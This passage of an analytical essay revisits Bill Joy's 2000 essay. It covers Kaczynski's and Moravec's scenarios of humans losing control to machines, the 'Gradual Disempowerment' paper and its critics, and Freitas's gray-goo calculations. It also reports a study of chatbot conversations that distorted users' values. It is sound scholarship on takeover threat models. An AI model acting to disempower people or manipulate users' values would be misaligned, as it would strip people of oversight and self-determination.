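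Two researchers who had spent their careers on programs that evolve doubted Kurzweil and Moravec's timing. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, said that people understood intelligence too poorly to build it. He compared the field to fusion power, which had made little progress in fifty years, despite billions of dollars, because the theory wasn't good enough. John Koza, who invented genetic programming, pointed to the enormous number of operations his programs needed to learn even a tiny piece of human perception. Kurzweil replied that a machine has to learn a skill only once, because people can then copy the result without limit. But when Holland asked him why he thought software was also improving exponentially, he mentioned only better development tools.

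Moravec expected robots to develop roughly as animals had. In his talk he predicted a general-purpose household robot with the abilities of a lizard, perhaps as early as 2010, and one that could learn like a mouse about ten years later. A third generation would rehearse its actions in a simulation of the world, and a fourth would add abstract reasoning. He expected the whole sequence to take thirty or forty years. Kevin Kelly, a Wired editor, rejected the premise and expected machines to fill many specialized niches without ever replacing people.

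Joy did not dispute Kurzweil and Moravec's view that human-level machines were feasible. He talked mostly about engineered diseases and giving up dangerous research, and he clashed repeatedly with Merkle, who defended nanotechnology. According to The Integrity Papers, Joy also worried that computers, including neural networks, had no values to guide their behavior. Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil got a laugh with a mock press release in which Joy announced he was ceasing all hardware and software development. Within half an hour, Kurzweil conceded that pressing ahead with everything would be naive. The panel never challenged Joy on the weakest point in his case, the step from fast hardware to intelligence, because the speakers who doubted that step directed their criticism at Kurzweil and Moravec.

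### The forecast in December 2026

Whether computers have become a million times as powerful depends on how one measures power. Moravec's billion instructions per second is a fair figure for a good personal computer in 2000. Nvidia rates its H100, a data-center graphics chip introduced in 2022, at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI. That is about a million times the computer of 2000, eight years ahead of Joy's date, and newer chips are faster. On 32-bit numbers, which are closer to what ordinary programs used in 2000, Nvidia's figure is about 67 trillion, a gain of 67,000 times. An H100 also costs tens of thousands of dollars, far more than a personal computer, so the comparison favors the forecast. Kurzweil's forecast was less accurate than Joy's. He predicted that computing power equal to his estimate of the brain's would cost $1,000 in 2023,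 but the twenty H100s needed to match it on 16-bit numbers would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars that year.

This gain came entirely from silicon chips, without molecular electronics. Chip designers got much of it by making one chip perform thousands of simple operations at once.

Machines can now do intellectual work that was beyond almost anyone in 2000. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for 167 years, and proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. It adds that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. Premise 1 requires a machine that can do the full range of intellectual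 work, which these systems cannot quite do.

Forecasters disagree about how long the rest will take, partly because they define the goal differently. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at 65 percent, as Digg reported. He means a machine that can do the kinds of thinking expected of a typical person. Lee (2026) compares several other forecasts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and expert forecasters in April and May 2026, and their median date was 2050 for a much harder goal, a machine that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a person.

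Recent experience favors the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd says, what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. If Legg is too optimistic to the same degree, the human-level machine he predicts will arrive by early 2030. That is a rough calculation from a short record, but 2030 no longer looks like the wild guess it seemed to many readers in 2000.

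Joy deserves less credit for his reasoning than for his date. Today's systems are neural networks, whose billions of adjustable numbers together turn an input into an output. In training, a program feeds the network examples, mostly text at first, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. Most of this work is multiplication and addition that can run in parallel, which is why graphics chips suit it. Joy reasoned directly from computing power to intelligence and did not foresee this training method, which was needed to get from one to the other.

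Kurzweil came closer with his networks that would read the world's literature, although he thought copying the brain was the more promising route. Lanier dismissed the possibility and made fun of colleagues who thought a neural network might grow "huge and fast enough" to have a moment of insight. But he also wrote that faster chips would not overcome the problems of software without "unforeseen intellectual achievements," and the methods for training large networks were achievements of that kind. Holland was right that engineers lacked a theory of intelligence, and they still lack one, but they have found that they can train an intelligent system without it.

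They also needed much more computing power than any single machine provides. Companies train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips at once, and linking 10,000 chips is equivalent to about thirteen more doublings of computing power. Spending on more chips therefore supplied a good part of the increase that Joy had expected from Moore's law. Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, had predicted that the forecasts of Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec would all fail because society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that surpass people, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*.

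The machines also arrived in a different form than Moravec and Joy had expected. Moravec expected abstract reasoning to come last, after decades of household robots, but AI systems were proving theorems before robots that could do general housework were common. Joy also imagined an intelligent robot, and thought it was only a small step from there to a robot species. The step is larger for a model in a data center. Its software is easy to copy, but people still have to supply the chips, buildings and electricity that each copy needs.

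## Kaczynski and Moravec on losing control to machines

As long as people supply the chips, buildings and electricity that intelligent machines need, they can in principle cut off the supply. According to premise 2, they could lose this ability or find that using it would do them too much harm. Joy took one account of how this could happen from Kaczynski and another from Moravec.

### Kaczynski's two outcomes

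Kaczynski had taught mathematics at Berkeley before he began his seventeen-year bombing campaign. In 1995 he sent the New York Times and the Washington Post a manifesto signed "FC" and threatened to send another bomb, with intent to kill, unless one of them published it. The Post printed *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995) that September, after the attorney general and the director of the FBI recommended publication. The FBI arrested Kaczynski the following spring.

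The passage Joy read in Kurzweil's book consists of three of the manifesto's 232 paragraphs, under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge." In them, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people can, so machines do all the work. Either the machines then make their own decisions, or people keep control of them.

In the first case, people drift into dependence on machines. Kaczynski doesn't expect people to hand over power deliberately or machines to seize it. As society's problems grow more complex, a stage may come when nobody can intelligently make the decisions that keep the system running. The machines would then be in effective control, because people couldn't survive without them. Each step is a sensible choice when people take it, so they have no obvious reason to stop at any particular one.

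In the second case, ordinary people may control their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite controls the large systems. Kaczynski thought this was already true in 1995. He expected that with intelligent machines, the elite would have better techniques for controlling everyone else and would no longer need their work. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would keep everyone fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, and would treat anyone who became dissatisfied. Kaczynski granted that people in such a society might be happy, but thought they would have no more freedom than domestic animals.

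These outcomes are less distinct than he makes them seem. An elite in charge of large systems faces the same complex decisions as anyone else and has the same reason to leave them to machines, so it could also gradually lose control. But a small group could do everything Kaczynski describes in the second case even if no machine ever escaped human control.

Joy's essay leaves out the paragraphs before and after the passage, which show what Kaczynski wanted it to prove. Just before it, he explains that he is imagining an industrial society that has survived and worked out its bugs, so the passage describes what happens if the system succeeds. Just after it, he supposes that artificial intelligence fails, and he dislikes that future nearly as much. Machines would still take over the simpler jobs, leaving a surplus of less able workers and demanding more training and docility from the rest. Or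 people might keep busy shining each other's shoes and driving each other around in taxis. He concludes that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences." He accepted that many people would die if the collapse was sudden, and he wanted his followers to destroy factories and burn technical books.

Kaczynski would therefore have opposed industrial society even if intelligent machines were impossible, whereas Joy's premise 2 concerns only such machines. They also disagreed about the remedy. Kaczynski argued that modern technology is so interconnected that anyone who keeps some of it ends up keeping most of it. If that were true, society could not give up a few dangerous lines of research and keep the rest, as Joy proposed.

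### Whether Joy should have quoted him

Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane. He also called Kaczynski a Luddite, but added that "simply saying this does not dismiss his argument," which Joy felt compelled to confront.

Joy was right as a matter of logic, because whether dependence leads to a loss of control depends on how people and machines behave, not on who makes the argument. An author's character does matter when readers have to take his word. Kaczynski gives no evidence for his claims about what elites would do, and he was describing futures that would justify a revolution, so those claims deserve little trust. The argument about drift requires much less trust, because readers can compare each step with their own experience of relying on machines.

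A more serious objection is that quoting Kaczynski rewards his violence. He got his manifesto into print by threatening to kill someone, and anyone who quotes it respectfully enlarges the audience he killed to get. Joy's essay helped enlarge it. The front matter of *Technological Slavery*, a later collection of Kaczynski's writings, reprints Joy's words about showing the passage to friends. The quotation also caused trouble for Joy, who complained in 2003 that readers had confused Kaczynski's words with his own.

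Joy could have made the same point without Kaczynski. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) trace the idea to the English novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. Butler predicted that humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man," and Kaczynski used the same image of domestic animals 132 years later. Butler thought humans might be better off that way. He was more worried in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he wrote that people put enormous labor into making machines breed better because they believe it is in their interest. E. M. Forster took up the theme in "The Machine Stops" (1909), a story about people who live underground and depend on one vast Machine for all their physical needs. Their world ends when the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down.

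Joy had encountered the argument in Kaczynski's words, though, and part of his essay is about his shock at learning who wrote them. Butler would have been a better source, but quoting him would not have fitted that story.

### Dependence and control

The argument is weakest at its last step, where Kaczynski treats people's inability to switch the machines off as proof that the machines are in control. But people already depend on electricity grids in this way. Shutting down a national grid for good would kill a great many people, yet people still decide who runs it, what it charges and which power stations to build. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. By its definition, people who survive are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful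 influence over civilization's direction and every realistic means of regaining it.

Kaczynski could reply that a grid doesn't make decisions too complex for people to understand. But patients also accept doctors' decisions that they couldn't have made themselves. They can judge a doctor by the results, ask for a second opinion or switch doctors. These checks work as long as patients can recognize a bad result and have another doctor to go to. If machines also report the results, and only other machines can check the reports, people may keep the legal authority to change course but not know when to use it.

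People could also lose the ability to judge because they stop practicing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions lose some of their capacity for judgment each time they bypass people, until citizens and officials still have votes and formal powers but lack the expertise to contest a decision. The argument is theoretical, and showing how fast such skills decay would take records from real institutions. But it identifies a way to reach Kaczynski's last stage that he didn't mention, in which people become worse at making decisions even if the decisions don't become much harder.

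The drift Kaczynski describes is therefore possible, but he doesn't show that it is hard to avoid. His argument would be much stronger if he explained why people who saw it happening would not get second opinions or keep a manual alternative or trained staff. His only explanation is that machine decisions work better, while Moravec's explanation was competition.

### Moravec's market

In the passage Joy quotes from *Robot*, Moravec writes that species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. His example is South America, which had marsupial versions of rats, deer and tigers when the sea still separated it from North America. After the isthmus of Panama rose, northern placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argues that robots would do the same to people in a completely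 free market, because in competing with one another they would "incidentally" bid up the price of matter, energy and space.

The story about marsupials is poor palaeontology. Geologists usually date the completion of the land bridge to about three million years ago, and animals crossed in both directions over millions of years. South America's native mammals included sloths, armadillos and many hoofed animals, and the ones that resembled deer were not marsupials. The continent's large marsupial-like predators seem to have died out before most of the northern carnivores arrived. Giant ground sloths lived alongside the newcomers until roughly 12,000 years ago and disappeared only after humans reached the continent. About a hundred species of marsupials, most of them opossums, live in South America today. Northern mammals did do better overall, so the story has some basis, but it doesn't show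 that a slight advantage leads to quick and nearly total replacement.

Moravec also made an economic argument that didn't depend on the marsupial comparison. It appears in his essay *The Age of Robots* (1993), which has a section with the same heading as the passage Joy quotes. Since the industrial revolution, he argued, each advance in automation had put people out of work until shorter hours and political reforms spread the benefits. Capable robots would displace so much labor that the working day would have to shrink almost to zero to keep everyone employed. Most people would end up amusing one another while robots ran the farms and factories. But people who sell services depend on customers with jobs in those primary industries. Once robots held those jobs, the money people spent on essential goods would no longer return to them, because robots don't buy entertainment. In Moravec's "ridiculous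 extreme," robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

The two versions seem to contradict each other, since essential goods become cheap in the essay but the necessities of life become too expensive in the book. Both can be true if manufactured goods get cheaper while land and energy get more expensive. People would be worse off if wages fell faster than the total cost of living.

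Suppose a robot can do a worker's job for $100 a day, so no employer will pay a person more than that. Bare subsistence costs $40 a day, with $20 spent on manufactured goods and $20 on things that take mostly land and energy to produce. Then suppose the cost of the robot and the price of manufactured goods both halve several times.

| | Most a worker can earn per day | Subsistence if land and energy prices stay the same | Subsistence if land and energy prices double each time |
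|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $40 | $40 |
| After one halving | $50 | $30 | $50 |
| After two halvings | $25 | $25 | $85 |
| After three halvings | $12.50 | $22.50 | $162.50 |

If land and energy stay at the same price, the worker can no longer live on wages after the third halving, even though nearly everything in the shops has become cheaper. If robot industries bid up land and energy, the worker can only just live on wages after the first. The figures are invented, but they show that Moravec's squeeze can happen without rising prices, as long as robots become cheap enough and people need something that robots can't make cheaper.

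### Comparative advantage and property

Economists have a standard reply to the fear that a superior competitor leaves nothing for others to do. Suppose that in one day a robot can make either 50 meals or 100 circuit boards, and a person can make either 10 meals or one circuit board. The robot is better at both. But to make one meal, the robot gives up two circuit boards, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. Everyone gains if the person cooks and the robot makes circuit boards. The person has a comparative advantage in cooking, and this would still be true if the robot were a thousand times as productive at both tasks.

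This protects the person's job but not their standard of living. Ten meals would take the robot a fifth of a day, so nobody will pay the person more than a fifth of the robot's daily rent. If robots are scarce and rent for $250 a day, the person can earn $50. If manufacturers keep building robots until the rent falls to $50, the person can earn only $10, which is less than subsistence in any row of the table. Draft horses also had a comparative advantage over tractors at some jobs, but farmers stopped keeping most of them once their feed cost more than their work was worth.

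James Case reached a harsher conclusion in *Progress in Robotics* (2000), his review of *Robot* for SIAM News. He expected robots to take away what little value remained in cheap labor, which he called the only comparative advantage that most poor countries seem to have, and to leave the vast majority of workers "unemployable at any wage." Strictly speaking, a comparative advantage can't disappear in this way, but the income from it can, so the distinction matters little to workers who need that income to live.

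Property is better protection, because robot industries that bid up the price of land have to pay whoever owns it. If people own the land or the robots, the competition that destroys their wages also makes them rich. Moravec wrote in 1993 that owners would go on collecting profits from fully automated businesses. He also described a proposal by James Albus, an automation specialist at the National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. The squeeze in *Robot* is therefore fatal only to people who own nothing and receive nothing from those who do. That could be most of humanity, depending on law and politics as well as on how good the robots are.

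### A comfortable retirement

Joy's excerpt does include Moravec's answer, which was taxation. Governments could support people "in high style" on the work of robots, perhaps for a long while. In the 1993 essay, Moravec had written that governments would tax robot companies, pay out the money as pensions and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth." He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race." Robots would not get the vote, and human voters' main job would be to protect their own benefits. Voters would require companies to build the law into their robots' software, along with clauses that made law-abiding companies band together against any outlaw.

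Moravec also described two weaknesses in this plan but treated neither as fatal. Communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away, so communities would have to compete by taxing less. And companies trying to please customers would come to understand human psychology so well that they could steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers," even though those same people, as voters, are supposed to keep the companies under control.

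Most importantly, the excerpt omits that Moravec didn't mind the prospect of machines replacing humans. In his synopsis of the book, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he grants that robots could displace humans from existence "rather quickly," but says this alarms him less than it does many people because he considers the machines humanity's "mind children" and its best hope for a long-term future. He thinks people ought to give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute." The Futurist (1999) quotes him as expecting them to share human goals and values. In a 1995 Wired interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said the robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

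Joy calls the passage "a textbook dystopia" and says Moravec believes that robots will succeed humans and that humans "clearly face extinction." He reports the prediction correctly, but a reader would naturally assume that Moravec meant it as a warning. Joy later rejects the idea that robots would be humanity's children, but while discussing Kurzweil's hope that people will move their minds into machines. He never mentions that Moravec, whom he quoted in support of Kaczynski, held that idea and took comfort from it.

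Moravec's comparison of robots to children is flawed because parents die whether or not they have children, while robots would displace people who could otherwise have gone on having human descendants. His own forecasts also give little reason to expect robots to treat humans as children treat their parents. He thought the future belonged to "wild" intelligences beyond human constraints, and in 1993 he imagined them in space, consuming any neighbor that failed to keep up. He added that this might routinely happen to humans who stayed on Earth too long before turning themselves into something faster.

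The retirement Moravec predicted for humanity closely resembles the society Kaczynski expected under soft-hearted liberals. In both, machines do the work, people have everything they physically need, and someone else manages the large systems. Moravec thought humans were well suited to idleness, since their ancestors often gathered several days' food in an afternoon. Kaczynski thought life without serious goals would be so purposeless that people would have to be altered to bear it. They disagree about whether comfort is enough for people who no longer have any influence, which better forecasting can't settle.

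Hillis's reply to Joy, that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, runs into the same problem. Gradual change does give people time to learn new skills, notice mistakes and turn back. It is also a fair answer about merging with machines, if each person can choose each step. But the drift Kaczynski describes happens only because it is gradual, since people would refuse the whole change if it were offered at once. Getting used to an outcome also doesn't show that it is good, since the people Kaczynski compares to domestic animals would be used to theirs. A better test is whether people at each stage can still reverse the previous one, and neither Hillis's answer nor Moravec's plan shows that they could.

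### "Gradual Disempowerment" and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest modern case that people could lose control without any machine rebelling. It doesn't cite Joy, Kaczynski or Moravec, but its argument includes both the drift into dependence and the competition for resources.

They start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. They argue that this is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't run without people. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to shoot. People easily overlook how much this protects them because nobody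 has ever lived without it. If AI does the work and staffs the security forces, and taxes come from its owners' profits, governments and companies will have much less reason to care what people want.

Unlike Kaczynski, Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people who see the danger may still not stop. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and will lose ground to it. Moravec had told Joy something similar at Stanford. In *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, he recalled the advice to American manufacturers facing Japanese competition in the 1980s to "automate, emigrate, or evaporate." The competitive pressure is probably greatest in war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will replace human operators with faster systems, partly because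 refusing may look irresponsible.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs. The first cause listed is the one Moravec described, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns this scenario into a flowchart that ends with displaced workers unable to afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen outside the laboratory, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

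Taxing the machines, as Moravec proposed, would meet those needs but would create a new dependence. Citizens who live on payments from the state lose their leverage over it and give it leverage over them. Moravec held up Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as models, because oil money and foreign workers supported most of their citizens in comfort. Kulveit and colleagues use oil states as a warning. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need to tax its people, so it can ignore them as long as it keeps the elite and the army loyal. The Gulf states show that a population can live well without doing most of the work, but also that this kind of prosperity doesn't bring political power.

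Owning shares might not bring lasting power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Because the aristocrats did not starve, their history is evidence for relative disempowerment but little evidence for absolute disempowerment.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the scenario leaves out politics. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse and imagine a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, which can slow or reverse a trend. He cites the military historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide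 whether to go through it.

This is a fair criticism of the paper's emphasis, but Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They also think competition changes the choice at Roland's door, because a country that stays outside may fall behind those that go in. Neither side has shown how strong the opposition would be compared with the pressure to automate. Jedlička expects major social conflict, and thinks the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, possibly before it arrives.

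Evidence from 2026 about how people delegate to AI is mixed. The researchers who worked with AI systems on mathematics that November handed over an enormous amount of intellectual work but kept authority over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says people often delegate this way.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a study of 1.5 million conversations between ordinary users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that risked distorting people's picture of reality, replacing their values with someone else's, or leading them to act against their own values. They did not count deference to the chatbot as harmful in itself. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but so many people use chatbots that even this low rate affects a large number of them. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm.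 Kaczynski assumed that people would hand over decisions because machines made better ones, but these users approved of help that may have left them worse off.

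## Self-replicating nanotechnology and gray goo

Kaczynski and Moravec imagined people losing control gradually, over decades, to machines at least as capable as themselves, whereas gray goo would need no intelligence and might take only days. Joy argued premise 3 most forcefully here, because if a nanomachine could copy itself out of living matter, one laboratory's mistake would endanger everyone.

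### Assemblers and doubling

Drexler's assembler would build things a few atoms at a time, by holding reactive molecules and pressing them against the exact spots where they should bond. Chemists, by contrast, normally mix molecules in a flask and let them collide at random. Since an assembler is itself made of atoms, one with the right instructions and materials could build another.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler illustrated how fast replicators could multiply with the example of one floating in a bottle of chemicals. It makes a copy in 1,000 seconds, the two then make two more, and after ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are over 68 billion. He added that the growth stops when the chemicals run out. A gray goo replicator could leave the bottle and feed on the living world. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere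 to dust in days. He used the name "gray goo", though the replicators wouldn't have to be gray or gooey, to suggest that something could out-compete all life and still be less inspiring than crabgrass.

Robert Freitas, a researcher at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, was the first to examine the physical limits on such growth in detail. In April 2000, Freitas (2000) estimated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* that the simplest replicator able to eat living things would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. The table starts with one such machine and assumes unobstructed doubling, at Freitas's speed and at Drexler's.

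| Doublings | Total mass | Time at 100 seconds each | Time at 1,000 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 kilograms | 1 hour 40 minutes | 17 hours |
| 80 | 2,000 tonnes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| 100 | 2 billion tonnes | 2 hours 47 minutes | 28 hours |
| 109 | 1.1 trillion tonnes | 3 hours 2 minutes | 30 hours |

The mass in the last row is roughly that of all the carbon in living things. More than half the time passes before the machines weigh as much as a bag or two of sugar, and half of the damage happens in the final doubling, so people who noticed the problem late would have almost no time to respond. But the calculation assumes that every machine always has raw materials, energy and a way to shed heat, and the technical debate after 2000 was largely about those assumptions.

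Freitas's paper misattributes Joy's remark about "a simple laboratory accident" to Drexler. Joy also worried that self-replication might be easier than anyone had thought, and cited an article by Kauffman about a peptide, a short chain of 32 amino acids, that speeds up its own production. The peptide is weak support for that worry because it joined two ready-made pieces that chemists had supplied, and would stop copying itself when those pieces ran out.

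### What the laboratories had built

In the summer of 1999, Joy learned about molecular electronics from Hasslacher and from Mark Reed, an electrical engineer at Yale. Reed had worked with the chemist James Tour on one of the field's best-known experiments. In *Conductance of a Molecular Junction* (1997), Reed, Zhou and colleagues reported sending a current through what they took to be a single molecule. They broke a thin gold wire, let benzenedithiol molecules attach to the broken ends, and adjusted the gap until a molecule bridged it. A sulfur atom at each end of the molecule held it to the gold. At room temperature, the junction conducted poorly until the voltage reached about 0.7 volts, and the result was highly reproducible.

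In July 1999, chemists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and engineers at Hewlett-Packard went further. In *Electronically Configurable Molecular-Based Logic Gates*, Collier, Wong and colleagues described switches made with rotaxanes, dumbbell-shaped molecules with a ring trapped around the bar. They laid a film one molecule thick over a set of metal wires and deposited a second set of wires across the top. Each crossing was a switch containing several million molecules.

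Each switch started out closed, letting current through. A positive voltage of 0.7 volts or more oxidized the molecules and permanently opened the switch, cutting the current by a factor of 60 to 80. The team wired several switches together to make two basic computing circuits: an AND gate, whose output is high only when all its inputs are high, and an OR gate, whose output is high when any input is high. High and low outputs differed by a factor of 15 in the AND gate and 30 in the OR gate. With ordinary resistors, the AND gate's outputs could have differed by a factor of two at most. The switches could be set only once, so they couldn't serve as a computer's working memory, and they deteriorated within a few days in air.

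The publicity was less restrained. The Los Angeles Times article *Molecular Computer Takes a Major Stride* said the work could lead to processors billions of times more powerful and compact than the best of the day. James Heath, who led the UCLA group, hoped to fit the power of 100 workstations on something the size of a grain of sand in about a decade. Joy doesn't say which experiment Hasslacher had in mind, but this one appeared that same summer and is a good candidate.

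None of these devices was a step toward a machine that could copy itself. A switch changes how much current flows, whereas an assembler has to pick up molecules, carry them and join them in a chosen order. People made the UCLA switches with chip-making equipment and a chemical film, and the switches themselves made nothing. They didn't even depend on a moving part, since the dumbbell worked about equally well without the ring. To build a self-copying assembler, engineers would still have needed a controllable arm, a stock of reactive parts, a set of reliable reactions, stored instructions and a way for the machine to reproduce all of these.

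For a few years it seemed that profits from molecular electronics might pay for the rest of nanotechnology, as Joy expected. In August 2000 Collier, Mattersteig and colleagues reported a switch made with interlocked rings that opened at 2 volts, closed at minus 2 volts and could be reused many times (*A catenane-based solid state electronically reconfigurable switch*). HPCwire (2000) counted dozens of molecular-electronics projects in the United States, including some at IBM and Motorola. According to IndustryWeek's *Technologies Of The Year*, researchers at Hewlett-Packard thought molecules could supplement silicon chips within the decade.

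The most spectacular results of the period were fraudulent. In 2001 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported transistors made from a single layer of organic molecules, and then transistors in which only a few molecules did the switching. Science magazine named molecular circuits the breakthrough of the year. Other physicists noticed identical noise in his graphs of different experiments. In September 2002 a committee found that he had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined, and Bell Labs fired him. Schön reported his molecular transistors after Joy's essay appeared, so the fraud casts no doubt on the work Joy had heard about.

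Even in the honest experiments, the molecules might not have been doing the switching. In 2004 Hewlett-Packard researchers reported similar behavior from three very different kinds of molecule and concluded that the electrodes, or the places where they touched the molecules, were mostly responsible. Tour later helped show how easily this could mislead people. Yao, Zhong and colleagues (2010), in *Silicon Oxide is a Non-Innocent Surface for Molecular Electronics and Nanoelectronics Studies*, found that silicon oxide, which experimenters commonly used as an inert support, could produce switching effects by itself.

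Heath and his colleagues built a very dense 160,000-bit molecular memory in 2007, but many of the bits they tested were defective. Silicon kept improving, and manufacturers had no reason to replace it with something less reliable. Joy had expected heavy investment in assemblers because he thought molecular electronics would be "enormously lucrative within this decade," and that forecast was wrong.

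### Freitas's calculation

Freitas wrote his paper in response to the discussion Joy had started, and Joy's essay is the first item in its list of references. He assumed that assemblers could work and asked how fast they could eat the biosphere, a process he called "ecophagy." The machines he considered were made mostly of diamond-like carbon. Living things would be their best food because they contain about 23 percent carbon by weight and can also supply energy, while ordinary rock has far less of both.

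He found that the machines could in theory consume everything in about three hours if each copy took 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to reproduce and can digest only certain foods. He then looked at what could slow the machines down. Drifting on the wind at 10 meters a second, they would need about a month to spread around the world from one place, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced places. A scarce element could also delay them. Existing designs used so much sulfur that collecting it might make each copy take up to 41 times as long, though a better design could avoid some shortages.

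Heat was a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machinery would release 100 million joules, a figure he took from Drexler. The Earth sheds extra heat by radiating it into space, and a warmer surface radiates more. He could calculate how much extra heat the planet could shed each second at a given surface temperature, and from that how long the last doubling would have to take. To keep the warming to about 4 degrees Celsius, which he thought was close to what climatologists would notice immediately, the replicators would have to take about 20 months.

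By Freitas's own figures, 20 months seems too long. He multiplied the 100 million joules by the entire mass of living things, although less than a quarter of that mass could end up in the machines. The result is about five times the heat he says the whole biosphere would release if it burned. The last column of the table uses the lower amount.

| Average surface temperature | Time for the last doubling, by Freitas's figures | Time if the heat is limited to what the biosphere contains |
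|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 4 months |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| 47°C | 7 weeks | 9 days |
| 100°C | 12 days | 2 days |

Four months would still give people time to notice and respond, so his conclusion still holds for machines designed to stay hidden. But heat wouldn't prevent a faster attack. Machines that boiled the oceans' surface in two days would also destroy the biosphere, and the heat would only make them easier to detect, so his argument depends on someone watching for them and having a defense ready.

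In one of Freitas's scenarios, "gray dust" would float in the air, copy itself using carbon dioxide, water vapor and nitrogen, and run on sunlight. Starting from a single machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread, the dust could block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it about three and a half hours later. Even careful observers might have very little time to respond, though Freitas hoped that improved dust monitors would catch it much earlier. His defense was to launch 88 kilograms of non-replicating machines from each of a million sites, about one per town, and have them drag an extremely fine net down through the whole atmosphere in 24 hours.

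Such a defense requires nanotechnology at least as good as the attacker's, built before the attack. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Joy as saying late in 2000 that any such shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it. Freitas's nets would be less dangerous than Joy implied, since they could not copy themselves, but Freitas did not show that anyone would have them ready before the first attack.

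Freitas, Joy's best-informed critic on gray goo, was more convincing about accidents. He thought a machine that could digest every kind of living matter was highly unlikely to arise by chance, because it would have to meet so many demanding specifications. Someone would have to build it deliberately or run experiments intended to create artificial life. He therefore agreed with Joy that people should give up the one kind of device that could cause gray goo, and recommended an immediate international moratorium on self-sufficient replicators made of non-biological parts. Computer simulations and replicators that couldn't survive on their own would remain legal. He also recommended constant infrared monitoring of the Earth from satellites and a long research program on defenses.

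Readers who took nanotechnology seriously disagreed about how reassuring Freitas's paper was. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities, but had several concerns. Another participant in the same online discussion objected that even if every figure was right, there might still be no safe path to nanotechnology. The participant argued that long before anyone could destroy the biosphere, countries would use molecular manufacturing to build better jet fighters and large numbers of nuclear weapons.

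### Smalley against Drexler

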